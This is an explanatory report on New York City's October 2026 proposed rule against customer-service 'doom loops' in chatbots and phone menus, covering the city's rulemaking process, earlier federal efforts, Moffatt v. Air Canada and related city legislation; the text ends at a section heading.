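# New York City's proposed rule on chatbots and phone menus in customer service

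## What New York City proposed in October 2026

On October 20, 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration proposed a rule on the chatbots and phone menus that businesses use for customer service. Businesses would have to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, stop sending them in circles, and offer a way to reach a person or an accepted substitute for one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is making the rule and would enforce it. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would probably make this worse (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). Levine said the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever its offices are.

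The rule is not in force as of early December 2026, and its text could still change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm client alert of November 17, still listed it as proposed. The city is taking public comments until December 18, according to an official announcement in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The administration calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, though a California law on the same problem starts on January 1, 2027, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports.

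### What a doom loop is

The city uses the term "doom loop" for the problem of customers getting stuck in automated customer service. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) describes it as a run of irrelevant menus and unhelpful responses.

For example, suppose a gym keeps charging a customer $60 a month after the customer cancels a membership. The customer calls the gym and picks "billing" from the menu. A recording reads out the balance, which includes the $60, and offers to take a payment. No option lets the customer dispute a charge. The recording then suggests the website, where a chatbot replies to the complaint with an article on how to read a bill. The customer rephrases the complaint and gets the same article. When the customer asks for a person, the chatbot gives the phone number that the customer already called.

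No one at the gym has refused the refund or even heard about the request, but the gym still has the $60, and the customer has to decide whether the money is worth another hour. In Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the commentator Markus Brinsa points out that the answer depends on how much free time the customer has. Someone with a free afternoon keeps trying after someone on a lunch break has given up.

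Customers stuck in an automated phone system sometimes need only a way to leave a message. Brinsa's essay retells an anonymous New Yorker's comment on the city's rulemaking website. A pharmacy had called to ask for information it needed to fill a prescription. To leave a reply, the commenter had to shout at an automated phone system for over four minutes. The commenter would have settled for a voicemail inbox and did not ask for a direct line to a person.

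### Phone menus, scripted chatbots and language models

How an automated system works determines what it can do about the $60. A phone menu, which the trade calls interactive voice response, is a fixed tree of recordings. The caller presses a key or says a word, the system matches it against a short list, and the match leads to another recording, a simple lookup such as an account balance, or a queue for an employee. A caller whose problem isn't on the menu has to pick the closest option and hope it leads to a queue. If it doesn't, the call ends or returns to the main menu.

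A scripted chatbot works much the same way through a text box. Employees write the answers in advance, and the software picks one based on keywords in the customer's message or a button the customer clicks. If a customer types "you charged me after I cancelled", the bot matches the word "charged" and returns the billing article. Rephrasing rarely helps, because the new message usually contains the same keyword.

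Newer chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to compose a new reply to each message. Such a chatbot can handle a complaint that nobody scripted, prompt the customer for the cancellation date, and keep track of the answer. Whether it can return the $60 depends on what the business has connected it to. With access to the membership records and permission to issue refunds, it may settle the dispute in a minute. Without them, it can only discuss the refund policy. It can also get that policy wrong, and a confident promise of a refund that the gym doesn't offer may waste more of the customer's time than a useless menu would.

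A better chatbot therefore doesn't remove the loop by itself. If it isn't authorized to fix the former gym member's problem and can't transfer them to someone else, they are still stuck, as they would have been with the phone menu.

The proposal covers any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, according to Sundaram. The test is whether a person is doing the talking, so the rule covers a phone menu from the 1990s as well as a chatbot from 2026. Much of the coverage suggests a narrower rule. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026), for example, presents it as protection from AI-powered chatbots.

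### The agency and the law behind the rule

DCWP licenses businesses, investigates them and takes them to court. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, told a City Council committee in April that it was "the nation's leading municipal enforcement agency" (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). During the Biden administration, Levine ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main national consumer protection agency. WilmerHale, whose clients include companies that DCWP might pursue, says Levine was known for aggressive enforcement there and expects more of it in New York, where Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff.

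The commissioner can issue subpoenas, though DCWP may first send a company a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice. If the two sides cannot settle, DCWP can sue in New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. It can ask the court to order the company to stop the practice, repay customers and pay civil penalties.

Most of this work is based on the city's Consumer Protection Law, which bans "any deceptive or unconscionable trade practice" in the sale, lease, rental or loan of consumer goods and services. A deceptive practice is a statement or omission that tends to mislead consumers. An unconscionable practice takes unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity, or leaves a gross disparity between what the consumer paid and what the consumer received.

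Both ideas apply to doom loops. A business that advertises customer support and then supplies a machine that cannot help has arguably misled its customers, and it has also taken money for something it did not deliver. DCWP has already sued CarGurus, a car-comparison site, over what the city describes as a misleading AI chatbot, along with junk fees and false advertising. But according to WilmerHale, DCWP cannot currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a rulemaking, so it needs a rule to use that part of the law against doom loops.

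### How the city makes a rule

The New York City Charter requires agencies to publish a yearly list of the rules they plan to make. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 through June 2027, announced changes to the Consumer Protection Law chapter of the agency's rules.

To begin making a rule, a city agency releases the proposed text and publishes a notice of a hearing in the City Record, the city's official paper. For example, *DCWP NOH Rules Relating to Adjudicatory Proceedings* (2026), published there on March 24, announced a hearing on April 23. The law requires at least 30 days between the notice and the hearing so that the public has time to comment. DCWP also gave the minimum notice for the customer service rule, with a hearing on November 19, but left the comment period open for another month.

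Anyone may comment through the NYC Rules website, by email, mail or fax, or in person at the hearing, and DCWP makes the comments public. The agency then considers them and decides whether to change the text. The city's Law Department must approve the final version before the agency publishes it. The rule can take effect 30 days after publication, or sooner if the agency shows a substantial need.

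The whole process takes roughly 75 to 90 days from first publication, according to a flowchart from NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, which follows the same procedure. Levine's department recently took about twice as long with its "Click to Cancel" rule, which requires businesses to make subscriptions easy to cancel. It published the proposed rule on April 8, 2026, and opened a 30-day comment period, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani, Commissioner Levine Announce First-In-The-Nation Municipal “Click to Cancel” Rule* (2026). The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced the final version in July, with an effective date of October 1. At that pace, the customer service rule would take effect around mid-April 2027, though this extrapolates from only one case. Levine has said that the date depends on how many comments arrive, and that companies will then get a transition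 period to make the changes.

None of these steps requires a City Council vote. DCWP is using power it already has under the Consumer Protection Law, so the mayor's administration can adopt the rule on its own, and a later administration could amend or repeal it through the same procedure. This is easy to miss, partly because headlines (including the one on Davy's piece) call the proposal a "law", and partly because Mamdani is also backing several consumer protection bills, which do need the Council's approval. One of them, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, introduced on November 12, would let DCWP challenge unconscionable practices more quickly. The customer service rule does not depend on these bills.

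### What the draft would require

The proposal has three main parts. A business would have to make clear at the start of an exchange that the customer is not dealing with a human representative. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that failing to do so would count as a deceptive trade practice. The automated system would have to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly steering people to menus that do not address their problem or giving them irrelevant or incorrect answers. The business would also be expected to offer a simple way to reach a person, such as pressing 0, or in some circumstances another way of getting help.

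News summaries tend to describe that last part as a right to reach a human. Gold writes that businesses would have to connect people to a human agent "quickly" if a chatbot cannot meet their request, and Sundaram writes that they would have to give customers the option of talking with a person. Brinsa's more detailed account in Chatbots Behaving Badly describes a looser requirement. A business that offers no way to reach a person would face a rebuttable presumption that it had broken the rule, which it could try to disprove. Pressing 0 would put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait time. If no employee is available, or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as a contact form, an email address or a callback request.

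This would still be an improvement for the former gym member. The gym could not keep answering the complaint with the same article on how to read a bill, and its phone line would need a way out of the automated menu. But if a customer called at nine in the evening, when nobody was on duty, the gym might be able to offer an email address and still comply with the rule.

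## 2023 to 2025: federal attempts to guarantee a way to reach a person

Federal officials proposed a one-button way to reach a person about two years before New York City did. They looked first at banks, where a customer stuck in an automated loop can end up with a late fee, and then at phone, cable and health insurance companies. By 2026 the Federal Communications Commission had moved on to a different complaint, that too many customer service agents were abroad.

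### The 2023 report on banks' chatbots

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that protects customers of banks, lenders and debt collectors. On June 6, 2023, it published *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report on those companies' chatbots. It did so partly out of concern that the companies would cut human staff, according to the Associated Press' *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* (2023). For the report, the CFPB reviewed the market and complaints it had received from the public. All ten of the largest US commercial banks had a chatbot, and more than 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still relied on scripted chatbots, though some banks had begun to try language models.

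Banks could save money by using chatbots. The CFPB cited savings of about $0.70 per conversation, or $8 billion a year. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from a 2017 forecast by the market research firm Juniper Research, but banks have an incentive to use chatbots even if the exact number is wrong. The CFPB also pointed out that people usually can't choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company, and that even when they can choose a company, they find out how good its customer service is only after signing up. Such a company can let its service get worse without losing many customers.

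Some of the complaints are much like the gym example. One person got a collection notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone system kept asking for account information and the online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another customer had a credit card payment due that day and couldn't get past the virtual assistant to pay it, so they expected a late fee. The CFPB called these "doom loops". It also warned about wrong answers, bots that miss a dispute because the customer didn't phrase it the right way, and the security of personal information people type into a chat.

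The CFPB quoted eight complaints and wrote that such complaints were becoming more common, but it didn't count them. At least one may not involve a chatbot, because the customer describes dealing with three "chat agents", who could have been people. The complaints are good evidence of how automated service goes wrong, but not of how often.

The CFPB said that a bank keeps all its legal duties when a bot answers for it. If the bank has to investigate disputes, it has to notice when a customer raises one, even in words the bot doesn't expect. If the law requires a piece of information to be accurate, the bank may be in violation when its chatbot gets it wrong. The bank also has to protect personal information, including whatever customers type into the chat.

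The CFPB warned that blocking access to human support could lead to violations of these duties. It did not claim that customers had a general right to talk to a person, and it stated in a footnote that the report imposed no new obligations. That October the agency's director, Rohit Chopra, was firmer. According to a later account in the trade publication CX Dive, he told reporters that when people ask for basic information about their accounts, big banks cannot "trap them in endless customer service loops".

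### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot can also harm a customer by giving a clear but false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided in February 2024 who pays for that harm.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for a partial refund within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused. After months of emails, an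 employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the linked page gave the correct policy.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link didn't help the airline either, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

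Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, reasonable care but had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

The ruling has little formal weight outside the case. The tribunal isn't a court, Business Law Today notes, and it handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step, since earlier cases had dealt with automated tools that companies programmed in advance. American courts don't have to follow the ruling, but New York officials took much the same view in 2026, that using technology is no excuse for breaking consumer protection law.

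A button for reaching a person probably wouldn't have saved Moffatt the money. Moffatt talked to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the first booking. The employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way, and there is no evidence that the deadline for applying came up. Employees Moffatt reached afterwards refused the refund. A guaranteed way to reach a person helps customers who can't get an answer, but those who get a wrong answer may not know they need a person until they have spent the money. Those customers need the company to be liable for what its chatbot tells them.

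### "Time Is Money" and the one-button rule

On August 12, 2024, President Biden's administration announced "Time Is Money", a set of plans to stop companies from wasting customers' time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024) accused companies of often making their processes slow on purpose, so that people would give up on refunds or keep paying for subscriptions. Most of the plans dealt with hassles other than reaching a person, such as airline refunds and health insurance claims that customers had to print out and mail. Four agencies made commitments to make reaching a person easier, but these differed a lot in strength.

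| Agency | Companies | Commitment | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Banks and other financial companies | Begin writing a rule that lets customers talk to a person by pressing a single button | Only once the agency had finished the rule |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Phone, broadband and cable companies | Open an inquiry into similar requirements | No. An inquiry collects information and may lead to a proposed rule |
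| Department of Health and Human Services; Department of Labor | Health plans | Call on plans to make it easier to talk to a customer service agent | No. Plans could ignore the request |

The CFPB also planned rules or guidance on when a chatbot or AI voice is unlawful, including when customers believe they are talking to a human. New York's draft addresses the same problem through its disclosure requirement.

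Even if every agency had followed through with a binding rule, the rules would not have helped the former gym member, because none of these commitments covered gyms, shops or most other ordinary businesses. A separate Federal Trade Commission proposal would have made it easier to cancel the membership, but it would not have given the customer a right to discuss the $60 charge with a person.

The plans also came late. Biden left office in January 2025, five months after the announcement, and the CFPB still had to draft its rule, publish it and consider comments. A planned rule has no legal force, and a new administration can drop it without a formal repeal.

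### Would a one-button exit make the lines longer?

Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on customer service, objected to the one-button idea in the week of the announcement. Its *US Government Tackles “Doom Loops” (But Risks Customer Service Chaos)* accepts that many chatbots work badly and that some companies go too far in keeping customers away from employees. But it argues that a well-designed phone menu finds out what callers want and sends them to the right team, while callers who skip it land in a general queue and may need a transfer. Everyone also waits longer, because more callers queue for an employee, including some the menu could have helped. Forrester added that companies that let callers switch to text messages would have less chance to offer this if callers left the menu too early.

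The harm from misrouting depends on the business. At a gym where one person handles everything, callers can't reach the wrong team. At a large company, the lost time can add up. If 20 callers an hour each spend two minutes with the wrong employee before a transfer, they use 40 minutes of staff time, about as much as seven ordinary six-minute calls. The company can avoid most of this by asking one question first ("Is this about billing or something else?") and offering the option to reach a person right after it. A rule that required offering that option before any question would prohibit this.

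The argument about longer queues is stronger, because waiting times rise much faster than the number of calls. A call center with ten employees and calls that last six minutes on average can handle at most 100 calls an hour. Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, assumes that calls arrive at random and that nobody hangs up. It gives an average wait of a little over one minute at 80 calls an hour, four minutes at 90 and ten minutes at 95. An exit button that raised the number of calls from 80 to 95 an hour could therefore make the average wait about eight times as long.

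The button may not bring in that many extra calls, because some people who press it would have reached an employee anyway, after several minutes of menus. They join the queue sooner but don't add a call. The CFPB cited a survey in which 78% of consumers who had used a chatbot needed a human afterwards because the chatbot had failed them. It's hard to know how far to trust this number, which the agency took from a Forbes article without giving the sample size. It also supports the case for the button less than it seems to. If those 78 of every 100 chatbot users already get through to an employee, and all 100 then skipped the chatbot, employees would have 28% more conversations. The call center in the example would go from 80 calls an hour to about 102, more than it can answer.

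Not everyone would skip the menu. Someone who wants an account balance has little reason to wait for an employee if the menu can read it out in 20 seconds. The risk is greatest at a company whose automated system works well but whose customers have learned from other companies to press 0 immediately.

The rest of the extra calls come from people who would otherwise have given up, such as the former gym member. Forrester counts more calls as a cost, and for the business they are. But a short queue doesn't show that a business serves people well if customers with real problems never managed to join it. Some customers may have to wait longer so that others can get help at all.

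A company can also hire more staff. In the example, an eleventh employee would bring the average wait at 90 calls an hour back down to about 1.3 minutes. So a one-button exit lengthens the wait mainly when the company doesn't or can't add staff. A large bank can add one person to a shift of ten fairly easily, but a gym with one employee at the front desk would have to double its staff, and an airline can't hire enough people in an afternoon to handle the calls from a snowstorm.

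Forrester suggested that the government encourage companies to improve their websites and apps so that customers don't need to contact them, and that it require alternatives to waiting on hold, such as callbacks. Better websites would help with routine requests, but a company that profits from unresolved disputes has little reason to build a good page for disputing a charge. Callbacks are more promising. They don't reduce the number of calls, but they move some to quieter hours and free customers from waiting on the phone. New York's draft allows callbacks, which answers much of Forrester's objection.

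### The FCC turns to foreign call centers

The FCC opened its promised inquiry on October 23, 2024, ten weeks after the White House announcement. It wanted to know whether phone, broadband, cable and satellite TV companies were making customers go through a "complex maze of chatbots and other automated tools", in the words of the Benton Institute's *FCC To Review Customer Support Offered to Consumers*. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert, *FCC to Scrutinize Customer Service Practices Across Communications Industry* (2024), the FCC asked whether companies should have to let customers dial 0 for a live person and how long a wait would be reasonable. It also asked what to do about customers who can't dial 0 because of a disability, and how advances in AI would affect a requirement to offer live support.

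The vote was 3–2 along party lines. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who voted no, questioned whether the FCC had the authority to set customer service standards for the industry and argued that much of the subject belonged with the Federal Trade Commission. Parts of the industry were also hostile. CCMI's *FCC Opens Inquiry Into Customer Service Provided by Broadband, Phone and Cable* (2024) accused the agency of micromanaging telecommunications and of making up its mind before reading any comments.

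In March 2026, with Carr now its chairman, the FCC voted to propose customer service standards after all. All three commissioners approved the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 26-52* (2026), which concerns call centers outside the United States. Phone, cable and satellite TV companies would have to tell customers at the start of a call if it was going to a foreign call center, and transfer them to an American one on request. Transferred callers could not be made to wait longer than those sent directly to an American center. The FCC also proposed capping the share of calls that companies handle abroad, possibly at 30%, and requiring foreign staff to be proficient in "American Standard English". It asked for comments on its legal authority, the point on which Carr had dissented in 2024.

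The proposal gives callers a way to get from one person to another, but it does much less for someone who can't get past the machine. In a news release, the FCC (2026) listed the proposal's main ideas, which did not include dialing 0 to leave an automated system. In a statement published with the proposal, Carr blamed foreign call centers for confusing service and delayed support (FCC, 2026). These are real complaints, but a customer who never gets past a phone menu has no foreign employee to ask for a transfer.

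An older FCC rule requires cable TV companies, under normal conditions, to answer calls within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time each quarter. But as the FCC points out in the 2026 notice, they don't have to buy equipment or run surveys to check whether they comply unless complaints show a clear failure. The 2024 inquiry had raised the possibility of extending the cable rules to other communications companies.

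Public comments on the call center proposal were due by May 26, 2026, and replies by June 22, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice Announcing Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers* (2026). There was no news of a final rule by early December.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, comes closer to what New York has proposed. It would require call centers to tell customers when they are communicating with AI and to transfer the call to a human in the United States if the customer asks. The FCC describes the bill as applying to businesses generally, so it could cover companies that the FCC doesn't regulate. It would also limit federal grants and guaranteed loans for businesses that move their call centers abroad. Congress had not passed the bill when the FCC described it in March 2026.

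## January to October 2026: how the city came to the rule

After the federal attempts stalled, two former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials took up similar work in New York City. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC under Biden, co-chaired Mamdani's transition team after the 2025 mayoral election. In December 2025 Mamdani chose Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection under Khan, to lead DCWP. The new administration first addressed hidden fees and subscriptions, and did not propose rules for automated customer service until October 2026.

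### Levine's record and the January orders

Levine had a personal link to the federal work on doom loops. He had advised Rohit Chopra when Chopra was an FTC commissioner, according to National Law Review's *NYC Dept. of Consumer and Worker Protection on the Vanguard* (2026). Chopra later ran the CFPB, which published the report on banks' chatbots and planned the one-button rule. Levine's work at the FTC included advertising, financial services, privacy and decisions made by algorithms.

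Under Khan the FTC wrote ambitious rules, and courts threw some of them out. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a national "click to cancel" rule for subscriptions. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The court did not decide whether the FTC could require easy cancellation. Companies can challenge a city rule in court too, so Levine has good reason to be careful about procedure.

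On January 5, 2026, Mamdani announced executive orders on junk fees (mandatory charges that a business leaves out of the advertised price) and on subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Levine told companies, "don't wait for a subpoena", and singled out gyms and apps. Executive orders set priorities for city agencies but don't bind businesses, so DCWP still had to write rules or bring cases under existing law.

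### The city shuts down its own chatbot

The new administration had also inherited a chatbot that Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. In the launch announcement from the NYC Mayor's Office (2023), one supporter hoped it would give owners more time to grow their businesses.

In March 2024 an investigation co-published by THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers about housing, labor and consumer rights. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It told businesses that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. It failed to give the correct minimum wage, and employers who followed its advice on tips would have illegally taken a share of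 them.

As in the Air Canada case, people who got a wrong answer had no obvious reason to look for a person. People may also be especially likely to believe a government chatbot. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told Fortune (2024) that the public gives government "a different level of trust". Los Angeles was more cautious. Its chatbots used material the city had selected and did not rely on large language models. Such bots can answer fewer questions but are much less likely to make up a law.

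Adams kept the New York chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions the bot would answer, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. That warning undercut the chatbot's purpose, since business owners were using it to find out what the law required.

In January 2026, at a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani announced that the city would shut down the chatbot. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. That is about 0.004% of the gap, and he acknowledged that the savings would not close it. A member of the transition team had read the news coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut. The city had taken it down by February 4.

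So the decision was mainly about wasted money, and there is no sign that Mamdani was already planning a rule for businesses' chatbots. The decision did spare the administration some embarrassment in October, when it proposed penalizing companies whose automated systems repeatedly give customers incorrect answers. The rule probably wouldn't have covered the city's bot anyway, because the Consumer Protection Law covers trade with consumers, and the city was giving free information to business owners.

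### Click to cancel

DCWP's first big rule under Levine carried out the January order on subscriptions. It applies to any subscription that renews automatically or continues until the customer cancels. Businesses must disclose the terms clearly and offer a straightforward way to cancel. When DCWP proposed the rule, the NYC Mayor's Office said that violators would owe civil penalties starting at $525 and restitution to the customers they had harmed. DCWP had also sent warning notices to hundreds of gyms and health clubs.

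The rule took almost nine months to get from the mayor's order to enforcement:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Mamdani announces the executive orders | – |
| April 8 | DCWP publishes the proposed rule | 93 |
| May 8 | The 30-day comment period ends | 30 |
| July 10 | The city announces the final rule | 63 |
| October 1 | The rule takes effect | 83 |

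DCWP finished the rule only about two months after the comments closed. It then gave businesses much longer to prepare than the 30 days the law normally requires.

The customer service rule will probably take longer than the earlier rule because its comment period, about 59 days, is nearly twice as long. If DCWP again takes 63 days to finish the text and gives businesses 83 days to prepare, the rule will take effect around May 13, 2027. That is about a month later than an estimate based only on the earlier rule's total time from proposal to enforcement.

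Even this may be optimistic. The FTC had already drafted a national click-to-cancel rule and collected comments on it, which probably made DCWP's job easier. Nobody had done the same for customer service, because the CFPB never finished its one-button rule. DCWP's junk fee rule, the other half of the January agenda, has also moved more slowly. It would make businesses include all mandatory fees except taxes in the prices they show, and it was still only a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale.

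The city expects click to cancel to save New Yorkers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Landmark "Click-To-Cancel" Consumer Protection Rules* (2026). The city made this forecast as the rule's sponsor, before the rule took effect, and two months of enforcement is too short to test it.

To help enforce the rule, the city opened an online complaint portal, which its own technology staff built in ten weeks, Newsroom America reports. DCWP can't try to cancel every subscription in the city, so it needs customers to report the ones that are hard to leave. It would depend on complaints even more to find doom loops, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot may never have reached an employee, and the company may count the conversation as a success.

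Like the FTC's version, click to cancel does little for the former gym member, who has already cancelled and needs the gym to deal with the $60 charge. The customer service rule could help in cases like this.

### Mamdani and Levine on AI

Mamdani had no simple position on AI when he took office. In July, McDonough (2026) wrote in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that the mayor personally avoided AI and faced calls both to use more of it in government and to restrain it.

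By the fall, Mamdani's public statements about AI were mostly warnings. On September 2 the city announced a moratorium on generative AI in schools, which *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) called the broadest in the country. Later that month Mamdani called recent AI news "incredibly alarming" but was vague about what the city could do, according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026). On October 19, the evening before DCWP announced the customer service rule, he spoke of a "complete abdication of federal law" on AI. He also said he would urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill expanding the state's moratorium on new data centers, according to *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026).

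Levine was more specific about what the city could do when he set out the administration's strategy in a speech at the City University of New York's law school on September 30. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he emphasized enforcing existing law and making the city better able to challenge technology companies. The invitation, New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026), had promised a discussion of how to use "existing tools", along with new safeguards, against corporations that hide behind chatbots to avoid responsibility.

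Before it proposed the rule, DCWP had also issued a joint policy statement on AI with the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's ban on discrimination, and the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxis and ride-hailing services. The city lists the statement among DCWP's AI enforcement actions, alongside its lawsuit against CarGurus. Agencies can use a policy statement to explain how they read the law, but not to create new duties. The draft rule would go further, and includes a clause under which the use of technology is no defense.

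Existing law works best against chatbots that mislead people. It is harder to use against one that discloses that it is a machine and says nothing false, but keeps sending the former gym member the same article. The more natural complaint is that the gym is taking unfair advantage of the customer, but DCWP can't bring that kind of case until it has a rule.

### The POWER Act and the UNCAP Act

Mamdani also wants to change who can enforce the Consumer Protection Law and how quickly. On October 6, two weeks before the customer service proposal, he and Levine announced the POWER Act (People and Organizations Winning Economic Relief). *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani’s Power Act* (Hagen-Smith, 2026), a press release from an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls it Mamdani’s first major piece of legislation. Harvey Epstein, who chairs the City Council’s consumer protection committee,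 is the bill’s sponsor.

The POWER Act would create a private right of action, letting people sue a business without waiting for DCWP. Consumers, workers, tenants and small businesses could bring cases, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (2026). Nonprofits could sue on behalf of themselves, their members and the public.

This could matter a great deal for the customer service rule, because DCWP licenses more than 45,000 businesses and polices many others, and it will never pursue every bad phone menu. With a private right of action, the former gym member could probably sue the gym for breaking the rule. Few people would sue over $60, but a nonprofit suing on behalf of 2,000 customers with the same complaint would seek $120,000.

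New Yorkers can already sue over some of this under the state's General Business Law, which covers deceptive practices and lets people recover their losses or $50, whichever is more. For customers in a doom loop, the POWER Act would add the most when a business treats them unfairly without deceiving them. In The Chief's *Ripped-off workers and tenants would get new rights under Mamdani-backed Council bill* (2026), Lorelei Salas, a former DCWP commissioner, gave the similar example of mortgage servicers that charge borrowers a fee just for making a payment.

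Salas also argued that people's protections would no longer depend on who is in power. This is only partly true of the customer service rule. If a future mayor lost interest in enforcing it, customers could still sue, but that mayor's administration could also repeal the rule.

Private lawsuits would also make the draft's vaguer wording matter more. People can disagree, for example, about whether help after a 20-minute wait is "reasonable and timely". DCWP can send a warning first and apply one standard across the city, while private plaintiffs might go straight to court, where different judges might interpret the wording differently.

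The companion bill, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention (UNCAP) Act, would let DCWP challenge unconscionable practices without making a rule first. Rulemaking now delays DCWP's response by at least 90 days, according to Newsroom America's *NYC Expands Power to Target "Unconscionable" Business Practices* (2026). The delay is especially harmful in cases like price gouging, since a store can raise its prices in an emergency and lower them again before DCWP has finished a rule.

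If the UNCAP Act had already been law, DCWP could have sued a company over a doom loop without proposing the customer service rule. The rule's presumption against businesses that offer no way to reach a person would still make cases easier to prove. Without it, DCWP would have to convince a judge that the particular loop was unconscionable. That might be easy with the gym, which charged $60 and provided nothing in return. It would be harder with the pharmacy whose phone system made a customer shout for four minutes, because the customer lost time but no money.

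The argument for keeping the rulemaking step is that it gives businesses fair warning. "Unfairly takes advantage" is a broad standard, and a company may not know that DCWP objects to its phone menu until the agency sues. In a rulemaking, the agency tells companies what it intends and lets them point out problems. Under the UNCAP Act, DCWP could still write rules but would no longer have to.

Neither bill appears to have passed as of early December. WilmerHale listed both as pending on November 17, five days after the UNCAP Act's introduction. The headline of Newsroom America's November 30 article suggests that the city already has the new power, but the article describes a change that the bill "will" make.

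## October 20, 2026: what the proposed rule requires

DCWP's draft customer service rule would ban certain uses of automated customer service and require businesses to keep records of how well their systems work. It also includes a clause about technology that would apply to everything DCWP enforces. Markus Brinsa's essay in Chatbots Behaving Badly describes the draft in more detail than the news coverage does, and it is the source for many of the finer points here, including the list of substitutes for a human agent.

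### Which businesses and systems it covers

The rule would apply to companies based elsewhere, such as an airline in Texas or an app developer in Berlin, as long as they do business in the city. These companies can't always tell which customers are New Yorkers. People keep their phone numbers when they move, and a chatbot may not have a customer's address until the customer logs in. Many companies would probably find it simpler to change their phone menu or chatbot for everyone. WilmerHale warns that DCWP takes a broad view of its jurisdiction, and advises companies to list their customer service chatbots now, while the rule is still a proposal.

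The Consumer Protection Law limits the rule to consumer goods and services that a business sells, leases, rents or lends, so a wholesaler's chatbot that takes orders from restaurants should fall outside the rule. It is less clear whether the rule could cover free services. Someone locked out of a free email account may have no one to call, but DCWP would first have to show that the company sells, leases, rents or lends the account.

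Within those limits, the rule would apply to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. Without the phrase "substantially all," a business could have an employee type "Hello!" at the start of each chat, leave the rest to a chatbot, and argue that the rule didn't apply because a person had done some of the communicating.

At the other end, an employee who looks up an order on a computer and explains the delay to the customer is clearly the one communicating. The difficult cases are in between. Suppose one employee watches 30 chats at once and clicks "send" on replies written by a language model. DCWP could reasonably treat this as automated, especially if the employee has no time to read the replies, though the company could argue that a person approved each message.

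### Telling customers that it is a machine

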